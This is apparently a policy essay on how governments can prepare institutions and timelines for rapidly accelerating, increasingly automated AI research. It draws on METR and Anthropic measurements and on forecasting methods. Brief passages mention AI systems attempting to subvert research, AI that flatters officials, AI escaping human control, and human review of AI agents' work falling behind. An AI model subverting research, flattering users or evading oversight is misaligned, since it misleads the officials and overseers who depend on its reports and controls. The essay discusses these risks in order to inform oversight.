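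The potential size of the AI workforce makes the argument more persuasive. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer could run enough AI to match at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. If the work could be divided perfectly, this workforce could do in hours what would take 100 policy experts ten years.

The argument fails if a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI might be able to disrupt public debate before it can help govern the systems causing the disruption. The argument also does not cover the case of an AI system that reliably obeys a small group. A group that had used earlier systems to seize power would have no reason to ask a later one to restore the balance of power.

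Waiting also rules out some remedies, such as a deal to share power before anyone has won. Governments can sometimes postpone the problem instead, for example by agreeing to ban settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now. That would leave time to get AI's help in deciding how to govern space.

Waiting also loses time that AI cannot make up. In the example above, the testing rule takes 450 days even with AI's help. In the explosive case, progress passes ten times its starting pace about 520 days (17 months) after AI research is fully automated. To have the rule working by then, the agency would have to start no later than about ten weeks after full automation, using whatever AI it had at that point.

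Officials also need access to good advice and a willingness to use it. If an American agency requested money for an AI adviser only once AI research was fully automated, it might have to wait 18 months for the next budget it could influence. By then, AI progress would already have passed ten times its starting pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments now agree confidentiality terms for future models with the main developers and start training staff to use AI advice. But leaders often choose human advisers for their loyalty or ideology, and might prefer AI that flatters them for the same reasons. Developers could make this less likely by training models to challenge users and present opposing arguments.

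Governments can leave many details for later AI systems to work out if they first settle who has authority. For example, once a government has the power to demand tests, it can wait to choose the exact tests that a model must pass, and they will probably be better if it does. It has to establish that power without waiting for better AI, because doing so requires votes that AI cannot supply.

### Advice that officials cannot check

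Officials often ask for advice because they do not know the answer, which makes bad advice hard to recognize. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a A$440,000 report to the Australian government. Deloitte had used AI on the report, which cited papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Anyone who looked up the sources could catch those errors, but a biased forecast or a subtle flaw in a safety test would be much harder to find.

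Using other AI systems to check the advice is not yet reliable. Chan and colleagues note that recent systems have become harder to oversee, and that people who do less of the work may lose the expertise to find and fix problems. Staff cuts also reduce this expertise. The Department of Transportation has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers, and plans to leave most of the drafting to AI.

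Speed also limits how much people can check. The experts who checked Consult's work spent less than two seconds per response on average, so they cannot have read all 50,000. This level of checking is probably acceptable for sorting comments, especially since the team separately read the responses from important stakeholders in detail, but it would not be acceptable for deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release.

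Poor office procedures can make officials even less likely to object. Some federal staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with an AI tool's recommendations about regulations, according to Notice & Comment. This requirement gives busy officials a reason to agree. For important decisions, agencies should require written reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting it.

Outsiders could catch some mistakes if they knew which rules US agencies wrote with AI, but agencies do not disclose this. As a result, people who want to challenge improper use of AI in court cannot tell which rules to challenge. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, describes this problem in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Agencies could fix it within weeks by publishing a short statement with each rule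 saying whether they used AI to write it.

Officials can also test an AI adviser whose work they couldn't do themselves. They can compare its past forecasts with what happened, put the same question to models from different developers, and ask for reasons a person can verify. None of these methods is enough alone. A model that forecasts ordinary events well may be wrong about an unprecedented one, and models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. Before an irreversible decision, officials should still take the time to understand the reasons for it, even if that gives up some of the speed AI offers.

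### The five questions applied

| Measure | Time to set up | Who must agree | When the chance expires | If AI advances faster | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools for officials | Weeks for chat tools, up to two years for sensitive work | The agency and its security officials | Once a crisis leaves no time for testing | They improve too, if the agency can change models quickly | Yes, while staff can still do the work |
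| Faster hiring and better pay | Months for hiring, possibly years for pay | The agency, and Congress for higher pay | Once new staff would arrive too late to learn the job | Staff can adapt, but need constant training | Yes, and cuts can undo it within weeks |
| Standing expert body | About a year | The government, and Congress to make it permanent | Once companies automate research out of its sight | It keeps up only with access to internal models | Yes, easily unless a law protects it |
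| New agency | One to two years after a law passes | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | One to two years before anyone needs its powers | It depends on how quickly it may change its rules | Yes, by a new law |
| Leaving a problem to later AI | No time, but access to the AI needs preparation | Nobody | Once the problem arrives or its remedies expire | Help arrives sooner, but so do the problems | Not if a remedy has expired |

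Governments should first hire technical staff and strengthen existing expert bodies. Both would help at any speed of progress, and AI tools are safer when an agency has people who can test them. A new agency looks reasonable if progress stays steady. In the explosive case it could be too slow, even if Congress created it on the day AI research became fully automated. If it took as long as the consumer finance bureau to bring its first enforcement action, that action would come about seven months after progress had passed ten times its starting pace.

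## How can policymakers judge how much time they have?

A government deciding whether to create a new agency has to guess how soon it would need one. Each governance measure has its own deadline, so there is no single date by which governments must be ready. Forecasters, however, usually give a date for one event, such as the arrival of AI that can do most human work.

Officials have to compare each measure's lead time with its own deadline, because the deadlines could be years apart. Rules that let outsiders see inside AI companies have to be in place before the companies automate their research. A ban on the domestic use of autonomous weapons has to be in place before a leader has a force of them, and how soon that happens depends on factories and budgets as well as software.

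Past laws and treaties give a rough idea of lead times. Deadlines are harder to estimate because most of them fall when AI reaches a certain stage of development, and the companies building AI own much of the evidence about when that will happen.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known public measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. METR timed human experts on 170 tasks and gave the same tasks to 13 models released since 2019. In March 2025 it reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 17.4 hours as METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

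Fox argues in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that a policymaker with time for only one indicator should follow METR's chart. The chart covers several years, and METR, an outside organization, runs the tests. METR takes no payment from AI companies but relies on them for access to unreleased models.

The estimates have become very imprecise, however, because the best models now solve some of the hardest tasks in the test. Understanding AI reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." METR's central estimate rose from 4.9 hours for the best Claude model of November 2025 to 17.4 hours in April. Taken at face value, the intervals around those two numbers allow anything from a slight decline to a twentyfold increase.

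The time horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. If Mythos Preview has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half, its horizon falls to about three hours. An agency that wants to know when AI could do a safety inspector's job should look at the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon may be more relevant for hacking, where an attacker can keep trying.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the results are therefore almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or endanger humanity. That seems too strong, since other tests point in the same direction as METR's. In April 2026 METR published early results in which AI agents completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. But the goal of rebuilding an existing program is exactly defined, which is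 usually not true of research.

Neither test measures how much AI speeds up the people who use it. METR tried to measure this directly in a 2025 experiment, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. In a later round, AI saved newly recruited programmers an estimated 4% of their time, though the uncertainty range included no effect. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the programmers and tasks that gain most from AI were most likely to drop out of the experiment. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so such experiments will get harder to run just as governments need the results.

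### The share of research AI does

Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 comes closer to what governments need to know. The company rated its research and development work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the ratings drew on internal records such as Slack messages. AI "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises, and "collaborates" if it does large parts under close direction.

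Some forecasters treat AI doing half of AI research as a warning level, so it matters what counts as "doing" the research. In August, AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of Anthropic's work, led 26% of it, and did none of it fully autonomously. If collaborating counts, Anthropic passed the warning level some time ago. If AI must lead the work, Anthropic was about halfway to that level in August, and if AI must work fully autonomously, Anthropic was still at zero.

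The figure also depends on who does the rating. Anthropic used its own models, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of letting AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic holds all the underlying records. It thinks other developers could produce the same index from their own data and have a third party check it, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

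Policymakers can learn little about the speed of research from AI's share of the work, even if that share is measured accurately. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. Research would go only about 35% faster, because the remaining 74% would still take as long as before. At a share of 50%, it would go twice as fast. Any further gain would have to come from AI helping people with their part of the work.

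Counts of code are misleading for the same reason. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in his own name, argued that if coding took up half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double the research completed. The rest of the code might be useful, but it could also be code nobody would have bothered to write before.

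The other half includes deciding what to work on, where AI is weaker. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue, though this is improving too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step matched or beat the human researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

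### Whether research is speeding up

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the best evidence so far on how fast AI capabilities are growing. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. They found that an index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

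METR estimates that the rate of progress has doubled, but this estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

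The number could still be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast if the calculation allows for that jump. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models, so some of it may have been Anthropic catching up.

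Outsiders can check part of this. Tadepalli tested the finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that three of four capability measures had accelerated around the time developers introduced reasoning models.

Most of the strongest evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but without the evidence, governments have to rely on METR's judgment.

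Anthropic's public reporting shows why outside access matters. The company has set a threshold for stronger security and monitoring, which it reaches when AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it reported publicly that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private data. The August statement was consistent with that number, but a reader could not have told whether the factor was 1.1 or 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in a share filing that it has crossed the threshold and is evaluating the implications.

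Staff impressions are much weaker evidence. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company as a whole was going about twice as fast. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had already found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because its sample was small and because of how it framed the questions.

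Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one model's unusually high score to more compute and organizational investment. Yet in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

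Both could be true if AI's help only made up for research getting harder, or if the effect grew during the autumn. Google controls the index and the data, so outsiders cannot tell. Even if the October finding was right, it would not show that Anthropic was also progressing steadily. A government watching for an intelligence explosion needs to know about the fastest company, whose progress an industry average could hide.

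### How earlier forecasts fared

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI's technical progress. In March 2025 METR projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, the best in April 2026 would have been under four hours. METR's estimate was 17.4 hours, and the low end of its interval was 8.5 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its test tasks. But if the horizon went back to doubling every seven months, it would reach a month in about March 2028, before the earliest projected date. If it doubled every four months, which is closer to the recent pace, it would reach a month in about May 2027.

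According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After METR's report, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong. METR found a speed-up similar to the one that *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers thought extreme, had predicted for a few months later, in early 2027.

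Bolder predictions have a worse record over the longer term. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need them. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, a deadline still a few months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* estimated a roughly 6% chance that this prediction would come true.

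Current forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), compares the main forecasting methods. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, while some company leaders expect it within four years.

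Forecasts for automated AI research point to earlier dates. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, and OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures and projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research now gives companies about a one in three chance of building superintelligence within a year.

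These numbers differ partly because they describe different events. The researchers who gave 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labor. Rewording a question can also move the median by 10 to 15 years. But RAND also finds that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

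The forecasters rarely have much independent evidence either. Several revised their views after the same METR report and could not see most of its evidence, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters. Company leaders know more, but their forecasts may be biased because a short one can attract investors and a long one can discourage regulation. The survey median is of little use for a deadline that depends on automated AI research, because it concerns a later event and the researchers answered before most of the evidence existed.

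### What governments could ask companies to report

Better data would narrow the disagreement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen indicators of how much research AI does, how fast AI progresses and how well people oversee the work. The table lists some of them and what a change in each might mean.

| Indicator | What a change might mean |
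|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | If they move from doing experiments to checking them, AI is doing more of the work |
| Number of researchers | If it falls while output rises, AI may be replacing them |
| How a company divides its computing power | If more goes to running AI researchers, automation is growing |
| Share of research spending that goes to equipment instead of people | If it rises, research depends less on human labor |
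| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | If it grows, mistakes become more serious |
| Errors that reviewers missed, found later | If they increase, oversight is falling behind |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert the research | If they increase, the risk of losing control is growing |
| What AI systems have permission to do | If permissions widen, people have fewer chances to intervene |

No single indicator is reliable, so the paper recommends using several together. If AI were making more high-stakes decisions while reviewers were missing more of its errors, a government would have good reason to worry, even if neither change looked alarming alone.

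Outsiders can estimate some of these measures, such as headcounts and the use of computing power, from public sources. Others are commercially sensitive, so the paper suggests that governments set up confidential reporting or publish only totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect secrets but hide a single company pulling ahead, so an agency should at least see each company's figures.

Anthropic has shown that a company can publish oversight data without revealing how it trains its models. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents worked on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Each week, an automated system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their work for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. That ratio might be adequate if the automated review is good. If the number of agents grew tenfold and people still looked at only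 50 records a week, that would be a warning that oversight was not keeping up.

Governments also need data to estimate r, which determines whether an acceleration would last. Chan and colleagues think companies should report how they divide research spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research.

The reports have to be frequent. Sarma and colleagues point out that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. Monthly reports would have shown the rise in Anthropic's AI-led share between March and August, while a yearly report could have missed it.

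### Whether to start now or wait

Officials will often have to decide before the data improve. Suppose a measure takes three years to set up, and officials think there is a 40% chance that its deadline falls within three years and a 50% chance that it falls within four. They then have a 60% chance of setting it up in time if they start now, and a 50% chance if they start next year.

Suppose success is worth 100 and setting up the measure costs 5. If policymakers wait a year, their chance of success falls by ten percentage points, a loss of 10. Waiting saves at most 5, and only if they learn during the year that they do not need the measure. They should start now, even though they may well be too late.

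In general, waiting loses

V × [F(L + w) − F(L)]

where V is the value of success, L is the lead time, w is the length of the wait, and F(t) is the chance that the deadline falls within t years. Only the chance that the deadline falls during the extra period matters. An optimist might put the chances at 10% and 20%, and a pessimist at 70% and 80%. They disagree about nearly everything, but each would lose 10 by waiting. With these values, officials do not need an exact forecast. They need only judge whether there is more than a 5% chance that the deadline falls in that particular year.

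The next table changes the numbers to show when starting immediately is a mistake.

| Situation | Success if they start now | Success if they start next year | Loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 60% | 50% | 10 | Start now |
| The deadline is probably far off | 98% | 96% | 2 | Wait, if they may learn that they do not need it |
| The deadline is probably too close | 4% | 2% | 2 | Find a faster measure |
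| Better tools will cut the lead time to two years | 60% | 60% | 0 | Wait |

In the third row, the measure has an average benefit of only 4 but requires 5 in effort, so it is not worth starting. A government that believed the shortest forecasts should therefore drop some slow measures and put the effort into quicker ones.

Waiting can also be the better choice if officials would learn how to design a better measure. In the original example, a year of research would have to raise the value of success from 100 to more than 120 to make up for the lower chance of finishing in time. A gain that large is possible for a detailed safety standard but less likely for a register of chips.

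Officials should be more cautious about measures that are hard to undo. Suppose a mistaken law would do 40 units of harm, delaying the law by a year would do 10, and there is a 30% chance that another year of evidence would reveal the mistake in time. Waiting would then prevent 12 units of harm on average and cause 10, so officials should wait.

Policymakers can often avoid committing to the whole project at the start by doing the cheapest part first. If drafting takes the first year and accounts for only a fifth of the total cost, they can draft now and decide next year whether to continue. This keeps the 60% chance of success and puts much less at risk. It does not work when the slowest part is also the most expensive, as with a chip factory.

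### Matching policies to signals

Sarma and colleagues recommend basing different policies on different kinds of evidence. Safety and security measures should depend on what AI can do, especially whether new capabilities help attackers more than defenders. Help for workers can follow changes in the job market, such as layoffs. Investment in innovation should continue regardless of forecasts.

This is sensible as long as the signal appears at least one lead time before the deadline. Layoffs can be a reasonable signal for retraining programs, because companies usually adopt AI gradually and governments can expand existing programs. Proof that an AI system can escape human control would be a poor signal to start negotiating a treaty, because the treaty would take years. The next table lists possible earlier signals for several measures.

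| Measure | Deadline | Signal to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Companies automate research out of public view | AI's share of research, and how much each company discloses |
| International limits on training | A dangerous training run needs too few chips to detect | Fall in the computing power needed for a fixed capability |
| Power-sharing agreement | Both sides know who will win | The gap between American and Chinese models, and each side's stock of chips |
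| Limits on AI in government | AI has replaced the staff who could refuse illegal orders | Staff cuts, and decisions that no person reviews |

Sarma and colleagues also propose two triggers for reassessing plans that assume AGI is many years away: AI completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Officials would only have to review their assumptions, and no rule would come into force, so a false alarm would do little harm.

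The first trigger may have been met almost immediately. METR published its results on weeks-long coding tasks in April 2026, the same month as RAND's report. But someone who wanted to avoid a reassessment could object that rebuilding an existing program is not a real software project. The second trigger is also open to dispute, because the share of Anthropic's work that counts is well above or well below half depending on what "substantially" means. Officials should settle such definitions in advance and name the person who must start the reassessment.

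More broadly, RAND advises preparing for a range of futures instead of arguing about which is most likely. Military planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how probable it is. But a government cannot prepare fully for everything. The start-or-wait calculation helps it choose by showing which measures lose most from another year's delay.

### Whether alarm produces bad law

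Talk of short deadlines could itself do harm. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that rapid progress may push policymakers into hasty decisions, such as overly broad or unenforceable restrictions. Congress acted with similar haste when it passed the Patriot Act. Also, if politicians pass a drastic law because they expect superintelligence in 2027 and it does not arrive, voters may ignore the next warning.

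Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts that premature rules could be badly designed and hinder progress. But he argues that waiting for a mature science of AI risk could take decades, during which society would tolerate high levels of risk. He recommends that companies treat safety practices like early versions of a product, which they release, test and keep improving. Critics should then ask how often a company revises its rules and whether it eventually settles the open questions, instead of faulting each version for lack of rigor.

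This works better for company policies than for laws, because a company can revise its policy quickly, while Congress may not return to a subject for years. Revision can also weaken a rule, as happened when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A law that lawmakers expect to improve later therefore needs an expiry date or an agency with the power to update it. It also needs outsiders who can object when an update removes a protection.

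Sarma and colleagues respond more directly to the shortest forecasts. If AGI arrives within one to four years, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend, but they see this as a reason to prepare faster rather than give up. Preparing faster doesn't have to mean rushing legislation, because legislators who start earlier have time to hold hearings and review the bill.

The objection is strongest against measures that are broad and hard to reverse, such as a permanent emergency power. It is weak against reporting rules, hiring or a draft treaty, which do little harm if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Officials can reasonably start those based on an uncertain forecast. Before they create a power that a later government could abuse, they should demand much better evidence than a trend line, or at least set the power to expire.
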